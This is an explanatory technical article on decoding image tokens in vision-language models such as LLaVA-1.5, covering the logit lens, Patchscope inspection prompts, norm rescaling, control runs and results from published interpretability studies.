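# Decoding image tokens and other non-text activations with text inspection prompts

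## Image tokens, hidden states and text inspection prompts

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes pictures as well as text. In most open VLMs, a vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, a small trained map (the projector) converts each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes the converted vectors in one sequence with the words of the question. A position that holds one of these picture vectors is an image token. Unlike a word token, it matches no entry in the vocabulary, so we can't look up what it means.

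One way to find out what an image token's vector encodes is to have the language model describe it. A researcher copies the vector from the model's run on the image, inserts it into a text prompt (called an inspection prompt) such as "Tell me facts about X" in place of the X, and reads the continuation. The technique comes from research on text-only models, and few published studies apply it to image tokens in the strict sense. Most read the same vectors with methods that take less compute, usually by listing the vocabulary items that match them best. The different methods can give different results for the same vector, so a finding can depend on which one was used.

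### One photograph through LLaVA-1.5-7B

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open VLM built from CLIP, an image encoder trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and Vicuna, a chat model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later version, LLaVA-1.5. Much of the research on image tokens uses the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

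Suppose a user gives LLaVA a photograph of a tabby cat asleep on a grey sofa, with a television remote beside it. According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA crops the picture to a square and resizes it, in this version to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and the encoder outputs one vector for each.

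The vector for one patch can contain information from other patches, because attention, the operation by which one position takes in information from others, runs in both directions inside the encoder. The vector for a patch of sofa, for example, can already contain something about the cat. Neo and colleagues also point to earlier work on "register tokens", background patches with unusually large vectors that appear to encode features of the whole image.

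The projector then turns the encoder's vectors, $Z_v$, into image tokens, $H_v$. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the projector in a wider version of the model turns a 576 × 1,024 table of numbers into a 576 × 5,120 table. The number of rows stays the same, so every patch keeps its own token. In the version built on Vicuna-7B, the 576 tokens then enter a language model with 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

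Newer models often merge several patches into one image token. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma 3 as averaging 4,096 patches down to 256 image tokens, so each token covers 16 patches. The model in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) also merges neighbouring patches before projection, following its Qwen3.5 backbone. It is therefore easier to say that a token covers a specific detail, such as a cat's ear, in LLaVA than in most current systems.

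Inside the language model, each position holds a vector that every layer updates by addition:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention step, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. For an image token, $h_i^0$ is the projector's output. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so each image token has 33 hidden states, one at the input and one after each layer, and what the token encodes is a separate question for each state.

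Attention in the language model runs in one direction only. With query, key and value matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ that the layer computes from its input, the step is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = 0 \text{ if } i \ge j, \text{ else } -\infty$$

where $d_k$ is the width of the keys. The softmax turns each $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so position $i$ receives nothing from any position after it. This is causal masking. LLaVA's usual input places the image tokens before the question, and so the cat photograph produces exactly the same image-token hidden states, at all layers, whether the question that follows concerns the animal or the remote. If a readout finds "cat" at one of these positions, the word cannot have leaked in from the question.

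The guarantee holds only if no text comes before the image. A question or system message placed before the image can affect the image tokens, and in training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question. The mask also lets each image token draw only on earlier ones, so the last can use information from all the other image tokens while the first can use none.

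### Training scores only the text

LLaVA's training maximises the probability of the answer tokens $x_i$, given the image $X_v$, the instructions and the answer so far:

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i})$$

Training has two stages, and only answer positions contribute to the loss. The first stage trains the projector on image-caption pairs (558,000 samples for LLaVA-1.5) while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. The second stage trains the language model too (665,000 samples). Neither stage compares the vector for an image patch showing a cat's ear with the word "cat". The training signal reaches that vector only through attention from the answer positions.

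Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as aligning image features with the model's word embeddings. The loss depends only on whether the frozen language model produces the right caption, so image tokens need not end up next to the right words. Neo and colleagues accordingly treat the projector's outputs as soft prompts, input vectors that steer a language model without standing for any of its words.

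Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, also observe that the usual loss contains no incentive to preserve image content at the image positions, and they treat this as a flaw. They add a second loss at those positions, which raises the probability of "cat" for image tokens inside a cat's bounding box and lowers it for those outside. Because this loss trains image tokens to be legible, finding words in such a model reveals little about ordinary VLMs. They also blame the mixing of visual and textual vectors in the attention layers, but this explanation is weaker than the missing incentive. When the image comes first, the causal mask lets information flow only from the image to the question, so the question's words cannot dilute an image token.

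### Reading a hidden state against the vocabulary

A language model turns its last hidden state into a prediction by multiplying it with an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary item. The logit lens applies the same operation to a hidden state from any layer:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix, though some papers omit it from the formula. The highest-scoring items serve as labels for the vector.

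Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets to zero everything the remaining layers add to $h^{\ell}$, although the model's real output depends on those additions. This is a stronger assumption when more layers remain. In the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B, they measured a gap of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers between the average word distribution under the lens and that of the model's final output. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top item under the lens was often the input word in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens corrects for this by training a separate linear map with an offset (an affine map) for each layer. A blank or nonsensical logit-lens reading can therefore mean either that the information is absent or that it is in a form the output matrix does not fit.

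At a text position, the output matrix scores candidates for the *next* word. An image token, however, is usually followed by another image token, and the model isn't trained on its predictions there. If "cat" scores highest at an image token covering the cat's flank, researchers count it as a correct label, even though the model was never trained to produce it at that position.

The embedding lens uses the other end of the model. It compares the hidden state with the vectors that represent words at the input, the rows $e_w$ of the embedding matrix, and returns the words with the highest cosine similarity:

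$$\cos(h_i^{\ell}, e_w) = \frac{h_i^{\ell} \cdot e_w}{\lVert h_i^{\ell} \rVert \, \lVert e_w \rVert}$$

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, point out that the two lenses are the same procedure with different settings. Both score the hidden state against a fixed set of reference vectors, keep the top few, and return their labels. The lenses also share two limits. Their labels are single vocabulary items, many of them fragments of words, so neither lens can return a phrase like "striped fur behind an ear". The reference vectors also stay the same while the hidden states change from layer to layer.

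### Patching and the Patchscope

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching, or patching, as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the saved hidden state carried enough information to cause the shift, and if the output doesn't change, the information was elsewhere.

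Patching of this kind locates information. In January 2024 Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed using it to translate information into words, by choosing a second prompt that invites a description of whatever vector arrives. Their definition has two halves. The source $(S, i, \mathcal{M}, \ell)$ picks out the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ that model $\mathcal{M}$ produces at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ while processing prompt $S$. The target $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$ specifies the inspection prompt $T$, the placeholder position $i^*$ in it, a mapping function $f$, the model $\mathcal{M}^*$ that runs the inspection prompt, and the layer $\ell^*$ at which the vector goes in. During the target run, one replacement takes place:

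$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is a hidden state of the target run. The model then computes the remaining layers and generates text as usual. If the two models are the same, $f$ can be the identity, which leaves the vector unchanged.

In one example, the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector comes from its last token, and the inspection prompt lists a few names with short descriptions before the placeholder. When the vector is taken from layer 1 or 2 of Vicuna 13B, the continuation describes a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 5 it describes the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 it describes Diana herself. This progression would be hard to see with a lens that returns single tokens.

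The logit lens is the special case where both models are the same, $f$ is the identity and $\ell^* = L$, the last layer. Only the output matrix remains to be applied after the replacement. The inspection prompt $T$ could influence the result only through attention in later layers, and there are none, so every prompt gives the same result. The tuned lens has the same target layer but uses a trained affine map as $f$. The embedding lens fits less well, because the model itself never computes a cosine with the input embeddings.

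For the cat photograph, $S$ is the picture with or without a question, $i$ is one of the 576 image positions, the source and target models are both LLaVA's language model, and $T$ contains only text. This setup decodes an image token with an inspection prompt in the strict sense. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not try it, since their experiments use text models and they list other modalities as future work. However, they count an older captioning method, which feeds an image model's output into a language model through a linear map, as a Patchscope across two models. By that standard, every LLaVA caption is also a Patchscope, with the projector as $f$, but it decodes all the patches together and does not describe any single token.

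The output of a Patchscope needs careful interpretation because it can include information that the inserted vector did not contain. Separating the vector from its source prompt keeps anything else in that prompt out of the continuation, but the layers after the patch can still add information. For example, a vector that encodes little more than whiskers and stripes may yield a sentence about a cat because the language model fills in the rest from its general knowledge. Wording the prompt, matching the size of the inserted vector and controlling for such guesses are separate practical problems.

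### Describable, nameable, causally used

A token is *describable* if some readout of it gives text that fits the image region. It meets the stricter standard of being *nameable* only if the correct object word can be read from it, or the correct name for a famous face or building. For example, if a readout of a token over the sleeping cat's flank returns "striped" and "fur", the token is describable. Those words would also fit a blanket, so they don't establish that the token is nameable, which would require reading "cat" from it.

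Published criteria for interpretability do not always require a description to fit the token's own region. Krojer and colleagues count a token as interpretable if at least one of five returned descriptions is concrete (visible in the region), abstract (related in concept) or global (present elsewhere in the image). If a token over a bare sofa cushion returned "cat", the description could count as global if a cat appeared elsewhere in the image. A percentage of "interpretable" tokens can therefore include some that are not describable in the regional sense.

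A readout cannot show whether the model *causally uses* the information. Testing that requires removing or replacing the information and checking whether the model's answer changes. Neo and colleagues replaced the image tokens over an object with an average image token, then asked the model whether the object was there. If "Yes" becomes "No", the model's answer depended on those tokens. A model may well infer an object from its surroundings, such as a remote from a sofa, so they kept only pictures in which the model failed to identify the object once noise covered it in the image itself.

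A Patchscope also involves patching, but it changes a run on the inspection prompt and not the answer about the photograph, so it is not such a test. If "cat" appears in the continuation, the language model can extract the word from the vector, but it may not have done so in the original run. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that VLMs' hidden states contain visual information whether or not the final answer follows the picture.

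One failed patch doesn't show that the model doesn't use a token's content. The same study found that patching only the last position, a common choice in text models, does not work for VLMs because visual information spreads across many image tokens. If a patch replaces one token on the cat's flank, the neighbouring tokens may still carry enough information for the model to answer "cat".

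## How an image token is patched into a text prompt and its answer checked

A limited literature search found no study that patches an image token into a text-only inspection prompt, whether with a Patchscope, SelfIE (a similar method in which a model describes its own hidden states) or a close relative. Krojer and colleagues compared three readouts on 15 VLMs and listed Patchscopes among the alternatives, but did not test it. The procedure below therefore extends the text method, and its predictions for image tokens are expectations rather than findings.

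### The steps

Suppose the photograph shows a brown dog lying on a lawn, and the model is LLaVA-1.5-7B.

1. Run the VLM on the photograph, with the image before any text, and ask which animal it shows. If the answer is wrong, set the photograph aside for now.
2. Choose an image position $i$ over the dog and save its hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at the input and after every layer, which gives 33 vectors.
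3. Run the inspection prompt, which contains only text, through the same language model. Record the length of the placeholder's state at the target layer $\ell^*$.
4. Run the inspection prompt again. When the computation reaches layer $\ell^*$, overwrite the placeholder's state with $f(h_i^{\ell})$, where $f$ may rescale the vector. Leave all other positions alone.
5. Let the model generate about 20 tokens.
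6. Compare the text with the image region, and with the text from control runs.

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat for other source and target layers. A quick check for programming errors is to overwrite the placeholder with its own saved state, which should leave the output unchanged.

Step 2 assumes that the image occupies positions in the language model's sequence, as it does in LLaVA. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that VLMs take in images in different ways and that each way needs its own patching code. Llama-3.2-Vision, for instance, uses separate cross-attention layers to let text positions attend to the image, so its text sequence has no image position whose state a researcher could copy.

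### Two inspection prompts

Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed the token-identity prompt to find out how early a text model settles on its next word. It has the form

$$tok_1 \rightarrow tok_1;\; tok_2 \rightarrow tok_2;\; \ldots;\; tok_k$$

where the tokens are random vocabulary items and the last one is the placeholder. A made-up instance would be "red → red; seven → seven; x". The demonstrations set a pattern of repetition, so after the patch the model should produce a word for whatever the vector encodes. The exact demonstrations seem to matter little: five random sets gave stable results in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2. Replacing them with padding made the readout less effective overall.

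The second prompt, the few-shot description prompt, produced the descriptions of Diana, Princess of Wales. It opens with "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", then describes Samsung as a "South Korean multinational major appliance and consumer electronics corporation", and ends with the placeholder x.

For an image token over the dog's flank, the token-identity prompt should return a single vocabulary item such as "fur", "brown" or "dog". "Fur" or "brown" would make the token describable, but only "dog" would make it nameable. The description prompt should return a more detailed phrase, perhaps "Domesticated animal" or "Breed of dog". However, its demonstrations are a country, an actor and a company, so the answer for a vector that encodes brown fur might be a fashion label or a film about a dog. A researcher could use demonstrations that suit photographs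 better, such as a wooden door or a wet road, but these would make visible objects more likely answers for every vector, including one that encodes nothing.

The two prompts also suit different layers. In four text models, the token-identity prompt predicted the final output better than the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards, but did no better than the logit lens in the first ten layers. The description prompt already gave sensible text in those layers. This favours the description prompt for image tokens taken from early layers, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored the token-identity prompt on whether it recovered the model's next word, which a text model may not have computed so early. An image token has no meaningful next word to recover, so that score can't be applied to it.

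A prompt can also target one attribute, as "The largest city in x" does for a country. In the text model GPT-J, such prompts gave a fruit's outside colour correctly in 71.0% of cases, compared with 35.5% for a trained linear classifier. With photographs, a correct answer would be ambiguous, because if the vector encodes "banana", the language model can answer "yellow" from general knowledge, whatever colour the picture shows. Photographs of a blue banana, which *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses for another purpose, would show whether the answer comes from colour encoded in the vector or from general knowledge.

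### A token covers a fragment

In text, the vector usually comes from the last token of a name, because the model has combined the whole name by that position. A dog in a photograph has no equivalent token. Its image tokens are ordered row by row, with tokens of lawn in between, and the last one might cover a paw.

How much of the dog one token covers also depends on the model. According to *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a single view of an image uses 576 tokens in LLaVA, 256 in InternVL, 169 in Idefics3 and 81 in Mistral-Small 3.1. If the dog fills a quarter of the picture, it occupies about 144 tokens in LLaVA and 20 in Mistral. Failing to read "dog" from one token is therefore weaker evidence in LLaVA than in Mistral. It makes more sense to decode every token over the dog and report the share that yields the word.

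Averaging the tokens over the dog into one vector takes less compute and may give a clearer answer, but that answer describes the whole region and can't show which token the word came from. Patching several tokens at once, each into its own placeholder, would keep them separate. Ghandeharioun and colleagues name multi-token patching as future work.

### Vectors of different length

Image tokens and word vectors often differ greatly in length (the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries). Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured both lengths at the language model's input in *The Unseen Bias*, using 1,000 samples from three image benchmarks. The last column is the ratio of the two average lengths.

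| Model | Image token after the projector (mean ± standard deviation) | Word vector (mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 ± 45.58 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 ± 25.73 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 ± 2.21 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 ± 2.03 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so dividing every image token by 37 would leave many of them far too long or too short. Each token needs its own factor:

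$$f(h) = \frac{r}{\lVert h \rVert}\, h$$

Here $r$ is the reference length from step 3. The formula changes the vector's length but keeps its direction. Scaling all of a vector's entries by one factor would be a poor correction if a few extreme entries caused the excess length. Krojer and colleagues examined the longest image token in each of the nine models they trained and found larger values across all dimensions rather than in a few outliers.

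The length of the patched vector mainly affects how much later steps can change its direction. In these models, each attention or feed-forward step works on a normalised copy of the hidden state but adds its output to the original. Because of the normalisation, positions that attend to the placeholder at the target layer receive nearly the same information whether the vector is long or short. However, adding an output of a given size turns a short vector much more than a long one. Li and colleagues call a long vector's resistance to this change "representational inertia".

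Take an illustrative vector with three entries, $h = (24, -32, 0)$, whose length is 40, and a reference length of 1. Rescaling gives $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$. Suppose the next layer adds $(0, 0, 1)$ in both cases:

- Without rescaling, the result is $(24, -32, 1)$. The vector has turned by $\arctan(1/40)$, about 1.4 degrees.
- With rescaling, the result is $(0.6, -0.8, 1)$. The vector has turned by $\arctan(1/1)$, which is 45 degrees.

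The target layers process the rescaled vector much as they would a word, and it may pick up associations that the image token did not contain. The original vector stays closer to what the VLM had at that position, and its length is the one at which LLaVA learned to handle image tokens, but the layers have less opportunity to make it word-like. Neither choice is clearly right, so it makes sense to run both and give every control vector the same length as the vector it accompanies.

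Li and colleagues improved LLaVA-1.5's benchmark results by adding a layer that matches vector lengths. But they trained the model with that layer in place, so their result doesn't show that rescaling an existing model's vectors is harmless.

The ratios in the table hold only at the input. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) measured median token lengths across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 versions with a frozen language model. Image tokens were much longer than text tokens only at the beginning, but in models they trained on a single task, the gap persisted through all layers. The reference length therefore has to come from the target layer.

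They also found a difference that rescaling cannot remove. Image tokens point in roughly one shared direction and text tokens in another, and the two groups remain separate inside the language model. In principle $f$ could correct this too. To patch between two text models, Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted a linear map with an offset on pairs of matching states. It is unclear what the pairs would be for image tokens, since nobody can specify the correct text state for a patch of brown fur. A map trained to send such patches to "dog" would also supply some of the answer itself.

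### Choosing the source and target layers

*Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with the same layer for source and target. For open-ended descriptions, it suggests a target layer earlier than the source, and its version of the Diana example puts every vector into the first layer. It reports that later target layers were generally less useful.

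One reason is what Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. If the patch is applied at layer 20, the placeholder holds the state of the letter "x" in all earlier layers, and the tokens generated next attend to those states as well as the patched one. For the name "Paris Hilton" in Vicuna 13B, the answers moved from Hilton Hotels to the right person by layer 6, but from layer 7 on the model described a "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Patching at the first layer largely avoids the problem, since few traces of the "x" remain.

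An early image token might fit best at a later target layer, around 8 or 16, where contamination is a risk. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input resemble text states from the middle layers more than they resemble word vectors. A full sweep in LLaVA-1.5-7B would take 33 source states times 32 target layers, or 1,056 generations for one token and one prompt, so a coarser grid is more practical. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* uses layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 24 for LLaVA in a different patching experiment. Using that grid for both source and target would take 64 generations.

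### Why a prompt can succeed where the logit lens fails

The best evidence that prompts can recover early content comes from text. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must identify John Lennon, whom the question never names, and then find his wife. They took the hidden state at "Imagine" from each layer, patched it into every target layer of a description prompt, and generated three continuations each time. If any continuation was about Lennon, they counted the source layer as encoding him.

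Across six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, this patching recovered the unnamed person or thing in 41% to 78% of cases. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, it succeeded for 56% of the questions the model answered correctly, and the first success came at layer 8.9 on average. The right name was not among the top logit-lens words in the early layers. For vectors taken from late layers, however, patching worked almost only when the vector was inserted after the final layer, which is roughly the same as using a logit lens.

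The two readouts can give different results because they decode the vector differently. The logit lens scores candidates for the next word, and after "Imagine" the next word is "is". Lennon's identity matters to later positions, so the vector can contain it without "Lennon" ranking high. A description prompt sends the vector through many more layers, which can turn the stored content into a name. The same applies to an image token, so the absence of "dog" from the logit lens's top words at an early layer is poor evidence that the vector contains no information about the dog.

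As with any Patchscope, the layers of the second run may compute part of the answer. If the state at "Imagine" contains "performer of this song" at layer 9, those layers could look up Lennon. The result shows that the vector at layer 9 holds enough for the model to reach the name, but the name itself may appear a little later.

With 32 target layers and three continuations for each, every source layer gets 96 chances to succeed, which makes an accidental success more likely. The risk is small for a name like Lennon's, which seldom appears by accident, but larger for a common word like "dog". If an irrelevant vector produced "dog" in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 96 would be $1 - 0.99^{96}$, or about 62%. The target layer should therefore be chosen in advance using separate photographs, or the controls should get the same number of attempts.

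### Asking image tokens questions without patching

The closest published work puts questions to image tokens by a different route. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, start from a VLM's ordinary run on an image and a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?". They calculate how small changes in the object's image tokens would change the model's final hidden state, and average the result over a few images. This gives one matrix $J_\pi$ for each question $\pi$. To read a new region, they average its image tokens into a vector $\hat{v}$ and score each vocabulary item $t$:

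$$z_t = w_t^{\top} J_\pi(\hat{v} - \hat{v}_0)$$

Here $w_t$ is the item's row in the output matrix and $\hat{v}_0$ is the average vector from the images used to estimate $J_\pi$. The same formula also applies to a single image patch. It is a linear approximation of the model's question answering. It is not a Patchscope, because no hidden state enters a separate text prompt.

With 16 examples for the estimate, the method identified colours absent from those examples with 51.2% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for the embedding lens and 72.1% for the full model answering normally. For object names, the accuracies were 24.3%, 10.6% and 28.5%, respectively. Because the method reads image tokens at the input, these results show that different questions can extract different attributes from the same vectors before the language model has processed them. This is encouraging for inspection prompts, which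 depend on the same flexibility. However, the accuracies come from averages over whole objects, and the single-patch readings appear only as examples.

The method also measures how strongly a question favours some answers before the particular image is considered. The full approximation contains a constant term, the average response to the question. With this term included, "blue" was about 33 times as probable as "red", and "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver". De Senneville and colleagues traced the bias partly to the images used for the estimate and partly to some words being more common than others. When they removed the term, the colour question began to produce answers like "taxi". In the end, they used the constant only to select 200 plausible answer words (5,000 for object names), then chose among them using the image tokens.

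### Controls for answers that come from the prompt

A Patchscope has the same problem, but it is harder to see. After three demonstrations in one format, a language model will write a fluent fourth description whether or not the placeholder holds anything useful. If the demonstrations are all animals, "Breed of dog" is a likely answer whatever the vector contains. Fluency is therefore not evidence that the answer came from the vector, and checking the answer requires comparing it with what the same prompt produces when the vector changes. The four controls proposed here cover the main possibilities, but they are not an established protocol.

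Leaving the placeholder unpatched shows which answers the prompt makes likely by itself. This control is necessary but easy to pass, because the letter "x" has its own meaning and the model may call it a variable.

Patching in a random vector of the same length as the image token's vector shows how the model responds to an input it can't interpret, which sometimes includes writing common nouns. But a random vector doesn't resemble an image token, so this test can't reveal whether all image tokens share a direction that makes the model write about photographs or animals.

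The third control, a token from another image, is stricter. The token should come from the same layer and grid position in a similar photograph without the dog, such as one of an empty lawn. It is better to use several such photographs. If "dog" still appears, the word may come from the lawn or from something common to all image tokens.

The last control should succeed. The researcher takes the hidden state of the word "dog" from a sentence like "A dog lies on the lawn" and patches it in the same way. If the answer doesn't mention a dog, the prompt or the target layer is unsuitable, and a blank result for the image token is uninformative. Because early image tokens resemble mid-layer text states, this control should use several source layers, not only the layer the image token came from.

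The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked for the expected word in the first 20 generated tokens, which is simple but misses correct answers that use a different word, such as "spaniel". Hussein and colleagues had a language model rate each description's similarity to the Wikipedia text from 1 to 10. For image regions, Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5 the picture with a red box around the region and a list of candidate words. GPT-5's judgments of whether a token was interpretable matched the human majority in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. When the candidates were full sentences instead of single words, GPT-5 more often found associations that might not exist. Since a description prompt produces phrases, it is safer to extract the content words before judging them. It is also safer to mix patched and control answers so that the judge can't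 tell which is which.

Suppose a researcher has already fixed the target layer and takes one token from each of 20 photographs of brown dogs. The model generates one answer for each photograph and 20 for each control. The counts below are invented for illustration. In the last row, the text state comes from the word in the column heading.

| Vector at the placeholder | Answers with "dog" | Answers with "brown" |
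|---|---|---|
| Image token over the dog | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| No patch | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Random vector of equal length | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Image token from a similar photograph without a dog | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Text state of the same word | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The baseline for each word is the highest score among the three controls that should fail. For "dog" the baseline is 4 of 20, so the image tokens add $(14 - 4)/20 = 0.50$. The text state adds $(18 - 4)/20 = 0.70$, so the image tokens achieve about 71% of the gain this set-up can detect. For "brown" the image tokens add only $(7 - 6)/20 = 0.05$, compared with $(17 - 6)/20 = 0.55$ for the text state.

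So if one of the answers is "A brown dog", the counts support reading "dog" from the vector but not "brown", even though both words fit the picture. If the text state of "dog" had produced the word only 5 times out of 20, the researcher would have had to change the prompt or the target layer before concluding anything about the image tokens.

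## LLaVA: image tokens turn into object words in the middle and late layers

Much of the early evidence about what LLaVA's image tokens encode comes from Neo and colleagues (released October 2024, published at ICLR 2025). They replaced image tokens to find which ones the model needs to name an object, then read the tokens at every layer with the logit lens rather than inspection prompts. The two experiments suggest that information about the object is already in its image tokens when they enter the language model, but becomes readable as a word only in much later layers.

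### Removing an object's tokens

Earlier research left it unclear which tokens would hold information about an object. In some image classifiers, the tokens at an object's location come to match the object's class. But if LLaVA relied mainly on register tokens in the background, decoding a token over a dog would reveal little about the dog.

Neo and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. They chose pictures with fewer than four labelled objects, in which the target was small and appeared only once. After they discarded pictures whose surroundings gave the object away, 4,318 remained. They then replaced selected image tokens at the language model's input with an average image token, computed from 50,000 other photographs, and tested the model in three ways:

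- They asked for a description and checked whether the object's name disappeared from it.
- They asked whether the object was in the image and checked whether "Yes" became "No".
- For a separate set of 100 pictures, they wrote questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started the model's answer with "It is a".

The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became wrong. High-attribution tokens are those ranked most important for the answer "Yes" by integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output.

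| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and tokens up to two positions away (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| High-attribution tokens (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

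Replacing the object's tokens and the adjacent tokens reduced object identification, as measured by the description score, by over 70%, which is the study's headline figure. Replacing only the object's own tokens reduced it by 33.3%, the same as replacing the 20 tokens with the highest attribution. Some information about the object therefore seems to be in the tokens around it, as expected from an encoder with bidirectional attention.

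The random control also shows that the replacement vector didn't disrupt the model merely by being unusual. An average of many different vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves, but replacing 40 random tokens with it had almost no effect.

The LLaVA-1.5 percentages may come from far fewer than 4,318 pictures. Before rounding to one decimal, the description and yes/no scores for object, register and high-attribution tokens are all multiples of 1/39 (for example, 71.79% is 28/39 and 51.28% is 20/39). A sample of 39 initially correct pictures would produce this pattern. The 95% confidence intervals would then overlap, at about 56% to 83% for the headline figure and 34% to 64% for the high-attribution tokens.

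Results from LLaVA-Phi, a version with a different language model, also support the comparison. Its scores vary in finer steps than LLaVA-1.5's, which suggests a larger sample. Replacing the object tokens and those adjacent to them changed 86.5% of its yes/no answers, while replacing 40 high-attribution tokens changed 26.6%.

Because the replacement took place at the input, the result shows that the model uses information already in these tokens before the first layer. This makes them reasonable candidates for an inspection prompt even at layer 0. The result doesn't show what form the information takes, or whether a prompt could turn it into words.

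### Where the object words appear

In the second experiment, Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and recorded the top vocabulary item. They measured the results on 170 COCO pictures with larger objects, which spanned about half the picture's width and a third of its height. For each picture, they found the layer where the correct class word was the top item for the most object tokens. On average, this was layer 25.7 out of 33, and 23.7% of the object's tokens matched there.

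An object of that size covers about 96 of the 576 tokens, so the correct word would come first at about 23 of them. This estimate is favourable because it uses the best layer for each picture. At any single layer, the average over all pictures is at most 23.7%.

Even at the best layer, this readout does not name the object for most object tokens, though it may describe more of them. Over a patterned sweater, the lens returned the fragments "swe" and "diam" (probably from "sweater" and "diamond") and the word "cross". Over a child's face, it returned "look" and "gaz". These readings fit the image, and some are more specific than the class label, but they count as failures. Some readings were in other languages, such as Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month".

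The readings matched the object's location well enough that Neo and colleagues suggested using them to draw rough outlines of objects. But the 23.7% measures only how many tokens inside the object return its name, not how many outside it do, which matters just as much for an outline.

In a picture of several apples, the logit lens showed numbers at background tokens that may have been the count of apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared afterwards. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model's own processing produced them. Text decoded from a late-layer token with a lens or an inspection prompt may therefore describe something other than the image patch at that position.

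The pattern was weaker in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family. Across 253 pictures, only 6.5% of tokens gave the correct class word at the best layer (on average, layer 25.1 of 29). Unlike LLaVA, this model also had some correct readings in its early layers.

### When the model uses the information

A word may become readable at a different layer from the one where the model uses the information. To test this, Neo and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in LLaVA-1.5, using the same 100 open questions. A score of 1.00 means blocking had no effect, and 0.00 means it made every answer wrong.

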